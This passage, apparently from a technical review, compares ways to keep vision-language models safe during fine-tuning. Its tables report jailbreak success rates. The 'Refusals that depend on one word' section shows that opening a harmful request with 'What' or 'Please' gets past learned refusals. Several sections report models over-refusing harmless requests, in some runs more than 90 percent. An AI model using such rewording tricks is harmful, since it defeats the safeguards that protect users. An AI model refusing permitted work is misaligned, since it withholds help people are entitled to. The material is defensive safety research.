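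### Mixing, a second run, or preferences

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee and colleagues compared ways of using safety data on VLMs they had trained themselves. With Llama 2 Chat as the backbone, they either mixed VLGuard into the visual instruction tuning data or trained on VLGuard in a second run, without the 5,000 ordinary examples.

They also tried preference training. Here each example has a request x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes

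−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The model therefore sees a bad answer as well as a good one, whereas VLGuard only shows it the good one.

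Lee and colleagues used SPA-VL, a 2024 dataset with about 90,000 examples, for image-text preferences and SafeRLHF for text-only preferences. For DPO, they switched the backbone from Llama 2 Chat to Tulu 2 because Llama 2 Chat had already been through preference training.

| Model and safety training | ASR, text | ASR, images | XSTest, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 VLM, none | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
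| Llama 2 VLM, VLGuard mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Llama 2 VLM, VLGuard afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |
| Tulu 2 VLM, none | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
| Tulu 2 VLM, DPO with SafeRLHF | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
| Tulu 2 VLM, DPO with SPA-VL | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

The second run on VLGuard was by far the safest and the most prone to over-refusal. It refused 73.2 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, more than the roughly 58 percent that Zong and colleagues saw when they left out the ordinary data.

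Mixing barely changed over-refusal and stopped most of the image attacks, but the text ASR fell by only about ten points. VLGuard contains no examples like the WildJailbreak prompts that dominate the text test. The mixed model's failure rate on images averaged 3.1 percent, but it was 39.5 percent on SIUO, a small benchmark in which a harmless picture and a harmless question together create a danger.

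DPO with SPA-VL gave intermediate results on nearly every measure. Its image ASR of 14.0 percent was worse than VLGuard's, but the backbones and data differed, so the table doesn't show whether preference training is a weaker method. Text-only preferences, like text-only refusals, had little effect on the image attacks.

The visual scores need to be read one benchmark at a time.

| Model and safety training | MMBench | MME | SEED-Bench |
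|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 VLM, none | 65.3 | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 VLM, VLGuard mixed in | 66.1 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Llama 2 VLM, VLGuard afterwards | 60.1 | 2.0 | 64.3 |
| Tulu 2 VLM, none | 66.3 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Tulu 2 VLM, DPO with SafeRLHF | 66.5 | 63.0 | 65.3 |
| Tulu 2 VLM, DPO with SPA-VL | 65.3 | 50.2 | 66.4 |

The second run on VLGuard averages about 42, down from about 64, and nearly all of the drop comes from MME. MMBench and SEED-Bench fell by only five and three points, but they should have fallen much further if the model had forgotten its visual training, as Lee and colleagues suggested. MME asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50. The model's MME score of 2 almost certainly means that it stopped giving yes-or-no answers, either because it refused or because it replied in sentences that the exact-match scoring didn't accept. The smaller MME drop after DPO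 with SPA-VL could have the same cause.

A factory that expects "defect" or "no defect" can't use an apology, so to a customer this model is hardly better than one that can't see the image. But the problem is much easier to fix, since a few thousand short, ordinary answers in the second run might well prevent it. Lee and colleagues instead merged a safety-tuned model with a task model.

### What the examples teach

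VLGuard has carefully chosen images, contrasting instructions and an explanation for every refusal. In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) removed these properties one at a time and repeated the post-hoc run with LoRA. They dropped all the harmless instructions, swapped the images for random harmless ones, and replaced every explained refusal with the same stock sentence.

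The variations made little difference on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 0 on FigStep and below 0.2 percent on MM-SafetyBench in every version. The one clear exception among the four models tested was a LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama 3, which had a FigStep ASR of 38.4 percent with random images.

They then took the idea to its end and used no harmful content at all. They picked 2,000 harmless conversations about medical images from the training data of LLaVA-Med, a biomedical VLM. In each one, they replaced an answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". The model learned only those words and not where to stop, so it remained free to add a reason of its own. With 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples, refusals made up

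2,000 / 7,000 = 28.57 percent

of the data. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent, are below.

| Test | Original | VLGuard | Refusals on medical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, ASR | 96.37 | 0.18 | 5.60 |
| FigStep, ASR | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| XSTest, harmful answered | 24.5 | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| XSTest, harmless answered | 92.0 | 77.2 | 90.4 |
| VizWiz, accuracy | 55.1 | 56.4 | 55.9 |

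The model refused nearly all of the attacks and almost none of the ordinary questions. Wang, Guan and colleagues argued that if it had simply learned to refuse 28.57 percent of everything, the attack success rate would have stayed around 70 percent and visual accuracy would have dropped by 15 to 20 percent. They concluded that LLaVA could already detect that the attacks were harmful, but a compliance bias had kept it from refusing them.

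The model may instead have learned to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, since neither FigStep's pictures of typed lists nor the medical images look like LLaVA's ordinary training data. Some of their results support this. The 7B model still answered 99.9 percent of harmless questions from LLaVA's training set, but only 88.4 percent of those from MMInstruct, which it hadn't trained on. The 13B model answered 85.9 percent. Wang, Guan and colleagues attributed the drop to the many requests for image descriptions in the medical data, which is also plausible. But refusing 12 percent of unfamiliar harmless questions is far from refusing 99.8 percent of FigStep, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the refusals.

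VLGuard's content clearly helped on the harmful XSTest prompts, which have no images. Training on refusals to medical prompts lowered the share of harmful prompts answered from 24.5 to 18.0 percent, while training on VLGuard lowered it to 3.5 percent. However, VLGuard also caused much more over-refusal on the harmless prompts.

The results differ when refusals are rare. Wang, Guan and colleagues also added refusals of harmless prompts to LLaVA-1.5's full visual instruction tuning, the same setting in which Zong and colleagues had mixed in VLGuard.

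| Refusals added | Number | Share of training data | FigStep ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| On harmless prompts, short run | 2,000 | 28.57% | 0.2% |
| On harmless prompts, full training | about 13,000 | 2% | 99.4% |
| On harmless prompts, full training | about 33,000 | 5% | 99.8% |
| VLGuard, full training | 2,000 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Adding 2,000 meaningful refusals to the training data stopped FigStep completely, while adding 33,000 meaningless ones had no effect on it. The meaningless refusals did lower the attack success rate (ASR) on MM-SafetyBench to about 60 percent in both full runs, but raising their share from 2 to 5 percent didn't lower the rate further.

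The results being compared come from two research groups with slightly different scoring, but a gap of 99 points is too large for that to explain. A likely reason is that a long training run gives the model time to learn exactly when the refusals occur. If they occur on arbitrary harmless prompts, the model can learn something narrow about those prompts that doesn't generalize to attacks. VLGuard's refusals occur on harmful requests. Because the backbone already represents harmfulness, the model can easily learn from a few examples to refuse such requests, and this behavior generalizes to attacks.

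So curated content isn't needed to restore refusals in a short repair run, where refusals make up a quarter of the data. It seems to help a lot when refusals are a small part of a long run, as they would be in most customer jobs. Protecting a large customer dataset therefore takes less safety data than the medical experiment alone would suggest, provided that the model learns to refuse because a request is harmful.

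### Refusals that depend on one word

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Mirage* that training on safety examples often doesn't teach a model to recognize harmful requests. In the VLGuard dataset, they found that more than 80 percent of harmless instructions begin with "What", while "Share" begins only harmful ones. A model can therefore lower its training loss by relying on the first word instead of the purpose of the request.

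To test this, they reworded each of VLGuard's harmful test requests in three ways, all beginning with "What", and counted the attack as successful if any of the three worked. They also reworded each harmless request once, to begin with "Share". The table shows the effect, in percent, on LLaVA-1.5-7B with full fine-tuning. The last two rows are unlearning methods, which Chen and colleagues proposed as a remedy.

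| Training | Harmful answered | Harmful answered, "What" | Harmless refused | Harmless refused, "Share" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.2 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 90.8 |
| NPO unlearning | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| RMU unlearning | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

The "Share" column shows that the VLGuard models refused over 90 percent of the harmless requests after a single rewording, while the original model refused 0.4 percent with either wording. Most of the VLGuard models' refusals must therefore depend on something as superficial as how the request opens.

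The "What" column is weaker evidence. It gives the attacker three attempts instead of one, and the untrained model's ASR also rose, from 64.3 to 90.3 percent. With one attempt, the mixed model answered 24.7 percent. The scoring also counted any relevant answer as unsafe, even though rewording a request as a "What" question can make it milder. In a useful control by Chen and colleagues, rewordings that didn't begin with "What" remained ineffective. Blanking out the word "What" also made the model more likely to refuse. The direction of the effect is therefore convincing, but 55 percent probably overstates how many answers would help anyone do harm.

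FigStep's attack success rate (ASR) of 0 overstated resistance to the attack. Three "What" rewordings of the prompt raised the ASR to 20 percent for the mixed model and 28 percent for the post-hoc one. Blurring the images, adding noise or shifting the colors barely changed it, so the shortcut is in the text.

Preference training can also teach a model shortcuts. Chen and colleagues tested an existing version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on 30,000 SPA-VL examples with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. Few requests in SPA-VL begin with "Please". Starting a request with that word raised the attack success rate from about 12 percent to nearly 30 percent with one attempt and above 60 percent with many.

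These results suggest that fine-tuning recipes that use few resources may teach a model only a shallow rule. The swaps in the previous experiments did not change results on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, partly because those tests use fixed wording, which a shallow rule can handle. Providers need to test with reworded prompts to find out what kind of rule a model has learned.

### Unlearning the harmful answers

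Chen and colleagues reasoned that if the link between requests and refusals causes the problem, the training data should contain no refusals. They adapted two unlearning methods from text models. Both minimize a sum of two losses, one that changes the model's behavior on harmful examples and one that preserves it on ordinary examples.

RMU works on activations. For a harmful request together with a harmful answer, it pushes the activations M(x) in layers 4, 5 and 6 toward a fixed random vector v by minimizing

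‖M(x) − c·v‖²

where c, which Chen and colleagues set to 10, controls the length of the target. On ordinary examples, a second term keeps the activations close to those of the original model. NPO resembles DPO with only the rejected half of the loss, and it drives the model away from its original behavior on harmful requests.

NPO and RMU were both far more robust to rewording. They slightly reduced accuracy on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, from 78.5 percent for the original model to 77.3 percent with NPO and 77.0 percent with RMU. For RMU, training with a tenth of the safety data recovered most of the lost accuracy but doubled the ASR after rewording, to 22.1 percent.

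A bigger drawback is that the model often gives irrelevant replies instead of refusing. After RMU, 94 percent of the replies to harmful requests were irrelevant. After NPO, 46 percent were irrelevant and 51 percent were refusals. The original model already gave irrelevant replies 30 percent of the time, but that is a fault rather than a safety feature. A person who asks a legitimate question about medication and gets an irrelevant reply cannot know that a safety measure caused it.

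This also makes RMU's low over-refusal rate hard to interpret. The 7.6 percent in the table includes only explicit refusals of harmless requests, so an irrelevant reply would count as a success. Before using RMU, a provider would have to check whether the model's answers to borderline questions make sense.

### Answers that reason about the image

Ding and colleagues (ICLR 2026) kept the safety examples and changed the answers. Their paper includes the best evidence on how VLGuard affects models newer than LLaVA-1.5.

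Most of the evidence suggests that training on safety examples weakens a model's general abilities. After post-hoc training on VLGuard, Qwen2-VL-7B's score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, fell from 51.0 to 41.6, and its score on multi-image questions from MMT-Bench fell from 62.9 to 45.8. InternVL2.5-8B lost only about two points on each. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a model that reasons before it answers, lost 18 points on MMMU and 21 on MMT-Bench, even though Ding and colleagues had added reasoning to the training answers. Most of the failed replies they examined began with "I'm sorry".

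These runs used VLGuard's own 1,000 or so harmless pairs but not the 5,000 extra ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues had found essential. The losses are therefore an upper estimate of what a careful provider would see.

A second test used MSSBench, which pairs the same harmless-sounding instruction with two different images, one that makes it safe to answer and one that makes it dangerous. After fine-tuning on VLGuard, InternVL2.5-8B responded correctly to 63.3 percent of the safe situations and 60.3 percent of the dangerous ones. But it had become prone to refusing instructions that came with any image, without distinguishing safe situations from dangerous ones. It refused 42.5 percent of the safe instructions with their proper images and 48.7 percent with a plain white image.

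Ding and colleagues then had a larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, rewrite VLGuard's refusals, keeping the original images and instructions. The new answers analyze the input, explain why it could be unsafe, and end with a safe response. They also built a new dataset, MIS (Multi-Image Safety), with 4,000 training examples that each have two images. A language model wrote harmful requests involving two objects and replaced the objects' names with references to the images. An image generator then drew the objects. For instance, separate pictures of a camera and a bedroom can together imply secret filming. The training answers identify what both images show, reason about the risk of combining them, and then respond safely. They added only 500 ordinary examples to these 4,000.

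The table compares versions of InternVL2.5-8B. The MSSBench figures are percentages of correct responses. The MOSSBench column shows the refusal rate on 300 harmless requests with images that look risky.

| Training | FigStep ASR | MSSBench, safe | MSSBench, dangerous | MOSSBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 99.7 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| VLGuard | 0.0 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 87.3 |
| VLGuard, reasoned answers | 0.6 | 88.3 | 35.4 | – |
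| MIS, reasoned answers | 0.6 | 87.7 | 40.0 | 20.3 |

Training on MIS also raised the share of safe responses on SIUO from 24.9 to 71.3 percent, and the average over five general visual benchmarks rose slightly, from 60.5 to 61.3. On the MIS test set, the attack success rate fell from above 80 percent to almost 0, but most of those images came from the same generator as the training images, so the benchmarks from other groups are more informative.

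Ding and colleagues say this improves safety without any trade-off in general abilities, which holds for the five benchmarks. However, over-refusal on MOSSBench rose from 5.7 to 20.3 percent, and the model handled 12 percent fewer of the safe situations correctly. This trade-off is still far smaller than with VLGuard, which had an over-refusal rate of 87.3 percent.

In one control experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the reasoned MIS answers to begin with "I'm sorry", and the model was trained on those instead. Correct responses in MSSBench's safe situations fell from 87.7 to 43.7 percent. Although only the answers had changed, the model became about as prone to refusing safe requests as one trained on bare refusals. An opening apology is a single pattern that fits every harmful example, and the model seems to rely on it much as it relies on "Share" in the requests. Answers that have to begin by describing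 the image don't offer this shortcut.

The MSSBench results show that the model relies more on the image, but they don't prove that reasoned answers would withstand Chen and colleagues' rewordings, because those answers could still depend on the first word of the request. Even on MSSBench, the model missed 60 percent of the dangerous situations.

### Threat images without refusals

*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes an unusual approach that uses neither refusals nor harmful requests. It fine-tuned VLMs on 700 generated images with a threatening atmosphere, showing things like warning signs, surveillance cameras and dark laboratories. GPT-4o-mini wrote the image prompts from abstracts of AI safety papers. Each image came with factual answers to six neutral questions, such as what the image shows or what the place is for. A filter removed questions with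 words like "dangerous". The hypothesis was that repeatedly seeing threats would make a model more vigilant without explicit instruction to refuse.

The method matched VLGuard on average across FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and a SPA-VL test for all four models in Yang and colleagues' main comparison. These are the results for the newest and oldest models, with refusals measured on harmless questions from the MM-Vet benchmark.

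| Model | Training | FigStep ASR | Average ASR | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 32.4 | 38.8 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VLGuard | 3.8 | 14.4 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Threat images | 5.6 | 14.2 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 78.4 | 68.7 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLGuard | 8.8 | 24.0 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Threat images | 14.2 | 23.8 | 1.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost less than half a point on MMLU and MMMU, two general knowledge tests. Sixty images were enough to lower FigStep's attack success rate from 37.0 to 7.2 percent on Gemma 3 and from 49.8 to 17.6 percent on Llama 3.2 Vision.

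If this holds up, it's an attractive method, because it needs no harmful material and causes little over-refusal. But it contradicts most findings on harmless fine-tuning data, which usually makes models less safe. Yang and colleagues also report no run with cheerful or neutral images in place of the threatening ones, so the improvement may not come from the threatening content. Training a model on thousands of short, factual descriptions could teach it to describe a picture instead of following the instructions in it, and that alone would defeat many image attacks.

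Yang and colleagues' own comparison of data generators makes this harder to dismiss. With the same pipeline and 60 images, data from GPT-4o-mini lowered the FigStep ASR of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 12.0 percent, but data from Gemini 3 Pro, with answers almost four times as long, only lowered it to 28.8 percent. They mainly credit GPT-4o-mini's clearer threat imagery, but add that its concise answers help the model produce short refusals. Data from GPT-5 had answers nearly as short as GPT-4o-mini's but resulted in an ASR of 22.8 percent, so length isn't the full explanation either. For now, providers have no good reason to rely on threat images alone.

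### A mix for 20,000 customer examples

Suppose a customer uploads 20,000 photographs of machine parts with short defect reports. The provider mixes in all of VLGuard, and adds 5,000 ordinary image questions so that the model keeps answering requests unrelated to machine parts.

| Part of the mix | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's examples | 20,000 | 71.4% |
| Ordinary image questions | 5,000 | 17.8% |
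| VLGuard, ordinary answers | 1,023 | 3.7% |
| VLGuard, refusals | 2,000 | 7.1% |
| Total | 28,023 | 100% |

Training takes about 40 percent longer than on the customer's data alone. In a batch of 128 examples, about nine are refusals.

No one has measured this exact mix, but its 7.1 percent share lies between two that Zong and colleagues tested with VLGuard, 0.3 percent in mixed training and 24.9 percent (2,000 of 8,023) in a post-hoc run. Both runs reduced LLaVA's FigStep attack success rate to 0. The 7.1 percent share is also far below the 66 percent that caused severe over-refusal.

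With refusals on harmless prompts, the provider would be in a much worse position, because 7.1 percent is close to the 5 percent that failed. To reach the 28.57 percent that worked, the provider would have to add 10,000 refusals to the 25,000 customer and ordinary examples:

10,000 / 35,000 = 28.57 percent.

That is five times as many refusals as in VLGuard, and the customer would be paying to train on all of them.

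The provider could also fine-tune on the customer's 20,000 examples first and then run a short repair by training on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples. This is convenient if the provider has already trained the model, but because the repair comes last, it can undo part of what the model learned for the customer's task, as the collapse on MME showed. Drawing half of the 5,000 from the customer's file would keep training the model to answer a photograph of a gear with a defect report.

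In either case, the provider should write the 2,000 refusals as reasoned answers in the style of Ding and colleagues rather than use VLGuard's originals, because reasoned answers cause less over-refusal than bare apologies. The provider can also reword the requests so that openings such as "What" and "Share" occur about equally often in harmful and harmless ones. Chen and colleagues' diagnosis suggests that this would help, although they used unlearning instead.

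The provider should also check whether the refusals suit the customer's use. VLGuard's training set includes 100 harmful images in its professional advice category, which covers medical, legal and financial questions. These examples are harmless for a maker of machine parts, but they would train a clinic's model to refuse to explain medicine labels, even if the clinic wants it for that purpose. Removing them leaves 1,900 refusals among 27,923 examples, or 6.8 percent, and should make little difference to the rest of the model's safety.

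## Freezing or regularizing the language backbone

Safety data repairs the damage that the customer's examples keep doing to the model's safety. A provider can also prevent some of that damage by limiting how much the language backbone changes during training. The strictest method freezes the whole backbone. Looser methods freeze a few layers, or train every weight but add a penalty to the training loss for changing the weights.

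### Freezing the whole backbone

If the provider trains only the projector, the model will answer text-only requests exactly as it did before. Text doesn't pass through the projector, so the unchanged backbone receives the same word vectors and assigns the same probability to every token. CogVLM's added modules also leave text-only behavior unchanged because they process only image vectors.

Freezing the original weights guarantees unchanged text behavior only if the trained parts don't process text. LoRA freezes the original weights, but its correction BA acts on text as well as on images. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained small edits to the hidden states of a frozen text model, Llama-3.1-8B, and its attack success rate rose from 7 to 41 percent.

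The guarantee does not hold when the user attaches an image, because the backbone then also receives the projector's vectors. Training adjusts the projector to make the customer's reference answers more likely, so its vectors can make the backbone more compliant as well as convey what the image shows.

Harmful images can also get through because the backbone learned to refuse text, a cause unrelated to the customer's data. MiniGPT-4's developers never trained its backbone on images, yet Zou and colleagues' classifiers still had trouble separating safe from unsafe image requests in its activations. Overwritten backbone weights can't explain that. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such failures to refusal computation that attends too little to the dangerous details of an image.

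Attaching even a blank image can change whether a model refuses a request. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) considers a user who can only attach a blank canvas or an ordinary photograph. It counts two kinds of failure: harmful requests that the model refuses as text alone but answers with the image, and harmless requests that it answers as text alone but refuses with the image. A provider that freezes the backbone still has to test for both failures.

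Early VLMs with frozen backbones kept their language skills but fell short on visual tasks, according to *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*. In the same paper, Lee, Kim and colleagues turned Llama 2 Chat into a VLM that averaged 48.3 on three visual benchmarks when they froze layers 15 to 31, compared with 64.3 when they trained all 32 layers. Freezing every layer would probably have lowered the average at least as much.

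A customer's fine-tuning job starts from a finished VLM, whose backbone has already learned to use image vectors. Training only the projector may be enough for a narrow task such as labeling defects, and it takes little compute to try first. But it can't restore safety the model lost earlier. LLaVA-1.5 with a frozen backbone would still have the weakened text refusals it acquired during visual instruction tuning.

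### Freezing only the safety layers

Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT) freezes a band of middle layers and trains the rest. Shen Li and colleagues proposed it for text models in 2024. To find the band, they looked for the layers where a model begins to distinguish malicious requests from ordinary ones, comparing the last token's hidden states for pairs of requests at each layer. In the first few layers, an ordinary request is about as similar to a malicious one as to another ordinary one. The similarities of the two kinds of pair diverge in later layers, and the band begins roughly there. To set its limits, they scaled the weights of candidate layers and counted how many harmless requests the model then refused.

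The band of layers has to be located separately for each backbone. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the published bands as layers 6 to 14 for Llama 2 Chat 7B, 6 to 12 for Llama 3 8B, 6 to 11 for Gemma 2B and 11 to 15 for Phi-3-mini.

Lee, Kim and colleagues applied SPPFT to visual instruction tuning. They froze layers 6 to 14 of Llama 2 Chat, trained everything else on the usual data, and repeated the run with other layers frozen. All figures are percentages, and the visual score is the average of the three benchmarks.

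| Frozen layers | Visual score | ASR, text | ASR, images | XSTest, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 58.6 | 97.3 | 25.1 |
| 0–5 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 21.3 |
| 6–14 | 65.2 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 27.4 |
| 15–31 | 48.3 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 26.1 |

Freezing the safety layers lowered the text ASR by 17 points without reducing visual performance and with little extra over-refusal. Freezing other layers didn't help, even though the 15–31 band is almost twice as large as the safety band, so the benefit doesn't come just from training fewer weights. The model with frozen safety layers still complied with 41.3 percent of the text attacks and more than 90 percent of the image attacks. Before visual training, Llama 2 Chat complied with 10.4 percent of the text attacks.

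The size of the gain is also uncertain. In the main experiment, the fully trained model had a text ASR of 54.4 percent rather than 58.6, which would reduce the improvement to 13 points. With Vicuna as the backbone, SPPFT lowered the text ASR from 58.7 to 47.6 percent and the image ASR from 97.3 to 93.7, while the visual score fell from 61.1 to 60.0.

A later test in 2025 was less favorable. Wang, Che and colleagues first trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B to refuse, using VLGuard and SPA-VL, and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on six visual tasks in turn, including driving questions, image classification and reading text in photographs. They measured safety on two parts of VLGuard and on Ch3EF, another safety benchmark. The task score averages all six tasks, one of which uses a captioning metric that can exceed 100.

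| | ASR, harmful instruction with harmless image | ASR, harmful image | ASR, Ch3EF | Mean ASR | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the six tasks | 0.18 | 2.04 | 6.37 | 2.86 | 11.78 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.88 | 25.34 | 25.46 | 42.56 | 65.68 |
| SPPFT | 77.96 | 47.96 | 13.14 | 46.35 | 61.06 |

SPPFT produced a higher mean attack success rate (ASR) than plain fine-tuning. It halved the ASR on Ch3EF but nearly doubled it on VLGuard's harmful images. It also lowered task performance: accuracy on ScienceQA was 64.0 percent with SPPFT and 81.1 percent without it.

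The results may disagree because the two VLMs acquired their refusals differently. Lee, Kim and colleagues' model inherited them from Llama 2 Chat, the model in which Shen Li and colleagues had identified the band of layers 6 to 14. The six-task model learned many of its refusals from image-text examples shortly before the test, and those refusals may depend on other layers. Providers should not assume that the published band for a text backbone still applies after multimodal safety training.

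Text experiments show more clearly how freezing fails. Lee, Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, a wider band than SPPFT would use, and trained the rest on 100 examples. When five were harmful, the model learned the task and still refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests, compared with 92 to 96 percent originally. When 15 were harmful, it refused only 8 to 14 percent. In runs on 100 harmful examples, freezing SPPFT's published bands protected four models no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

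To find out why, they copied the original model's hidden state into the damaged model, one layer at a time, and looked for the shallowest layer at which this restored a good share of the refusals. That was layer 15 after unrestricted training, and layer 27 or 28 when layers 0 to 17 were frozen. The frozen layers were intact, but changes in the layers above them were enough to stop the refusals. Freezing a band of layers may protect a customer whose training file contains a few harmful items by accident, but the protection disappears quickly as the number of harmful items grows.

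### A penalty on each weight

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 for networks that learn several tasks in turn, freezes nothing. It lets every weight move but makes movement expensive for the weights that matter most to an earlier skill. Training minimizes

L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight during training, θᵢ* is its original value, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates its importance. To protect refusals, the provider would run a calibration set of harmful requests and safe answers through the original model, take the derivative of each answer's log probability with respect to the weight, square it, and average. A weight gets a large F if a small change in it would strongly affect the probability of the safe answers.

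With LoRA, the difference θᵢ − θᵢ* is an entry of BA. The provider still needs one F value for each original weight, so the full set is as large as the model.

A toy model with one weight, w, shows the tradeoff between penalty strength and fitting the task. The weight starts at 0, and the task loss is (1 − w)², so the customer's data pulls w toward 1. If F is 2, the penalty is λw², and the total loss is smallest at w = 1/(1 + λ).

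| λ | Final w | Task loss | Squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Before training, the task loss is 1. A weak penalty (λ = 0.25) reduces the squared movement by 36 percent and the possible task improvement by only 4 percent. Raising λ from 1 to 4 reduces the squared movement by another 21 percentage points but the improvement by another 39. If F were 0, the weight would reach 1 for any λ. How much task improvement is lost with EWC therefore depends on how far the task and the refusals rely on the same weights.

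In the six-task test, EWC made almost no difference. Its mean ASR was 42.35 percent and its task score 65.85, compared with 42.56 percent and 65.68 for plain fine-tuning. When Wang, Che and colleagues made 0.1 percent of the training data harmful, EWC's mean ASR was 59.45 percent, slightly worse than 58.22 percent for plain fine-tuning.

A penalty strong enough to restrict training should also have changed the task score, so this one was probably too weak or protected the wrong weights. EWC normally protects earlier tasks, and F values computed from driving questions would be a poor measure of which weights matter for refusals. The result is a reason not to use EWC with ordinary settings, but it doesn't rule out a stronger version based on safety data.

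EWC also has weaknesses that tuning λ won't fix. It scores each weight separately, so it can miss damage that occurs only when several weights move together. And F describes the model at its starting weights, so it becomes less reliable as training moves the model away from them.

### A penalty on changed answers

Many different weight changes can leave a model's answers the same, so a provider may prefer to penalize changes in the answers directly. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) does this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Added to the task loss with strength λ, the penalty gives

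L_task(θ) + λ · average over safety prompts x of Σ_y P₀(y|x) log [P₀(y|x) / P_θ(y|x)]

where P₀ is the frozen original model, P_θ is the model in training, and y ranges over the possible outputs. In practice, the provider computes the sum over the vocabulary at each token position.

For example, suppose that the original model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90 percent of the time and "Sure" 10 percent of the time. If fine-tuning shifts this to 80 and 20 percent, the divergence is

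0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04

At 50 and 50 percent it is about 0.37, ten times as much, so the penalty tolerates small shifts and strongly resists large ones.

The KL penalty uses the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas ordinary safety training only raises the probability of one written refusal. The full set of probabilities carries more information about how the original model handles the request, and the provider doesn't have to write any refusals. With LoRA, the provider can get these probabilities by switching off the update BA, but this requires an extra pass through the model for each safety prompt.

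But the penalty also preserves the original model's bad answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers about two thirds of FigStep's attacks, and a KL penalty on those prompts would train the customer's model to keep answering them. The provider should therefore apply the penalty only to prompts that the original model handles well and cover the others with safety data. For a VLM, the prompts also need images, because a penalty computed on text alone does not directly limit the model's behavior when an image is present.

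*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the KL penalty only to the tokens that matter for safety, leaving the model freer to change the rest of its output. Its experiments used rank-8 LoRA on text tasks such as classifying news and solving school math problems.

No choice of λ removes the conflict between safety and task performance. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes training with a penalty on the loss over safety data and proves an upper bound on the shortfall in task performance. The bound loosens as λ increases. It covers the worst case, so the actual shortfall on a particular task may be small.

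### A penalty on the refusal direction

A third kind of penalty acts on hidden states. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) computes a refusal direction, r, at each layer by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for malicious ones and scaling the result to length 1. Adding r to a hidden state makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes the model more likely to comply.

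Recomputing r during training on harmless data showed that it had turned away from its original direction, most sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the data). Drift was always strong in the deeper layers. The sharp early turn fits Cao and colleagues' finding that much of the rise in compliance with harmful requests comes within the first few dozen steps.

Their method, ProCon, measures how far each hidden state h lies along the original r and penalizes any change in that number:

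L_task(θ) + α Σ_l Σ_j | r_l · h_{l,j}(θ) − r_l · h_{l,j}(θ₀) |

The sums run over all layers l and all answer tokens j, θ₀ is the original model, and α sets the strength. The provider needs malicious prompts to compute r, but the penalty uses the customer's examples.

Keeping α at 1 or 2 throughout training made the models safer but worse at the task. Du and colleagues therefore also tried a strong penalty for the first few epochs and none after that. They trained three text models with rank-8 LoRA on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples. Each cell gives the ASR, then the task accuracy, in percent.

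| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 / 41.6 | 5.7 / 73.6 | 18.9 / 63.4 |
| Plain LoRA | 61.2 / 66.0 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 75.0 |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8 / 66.2 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 36.3 / 74.8 |
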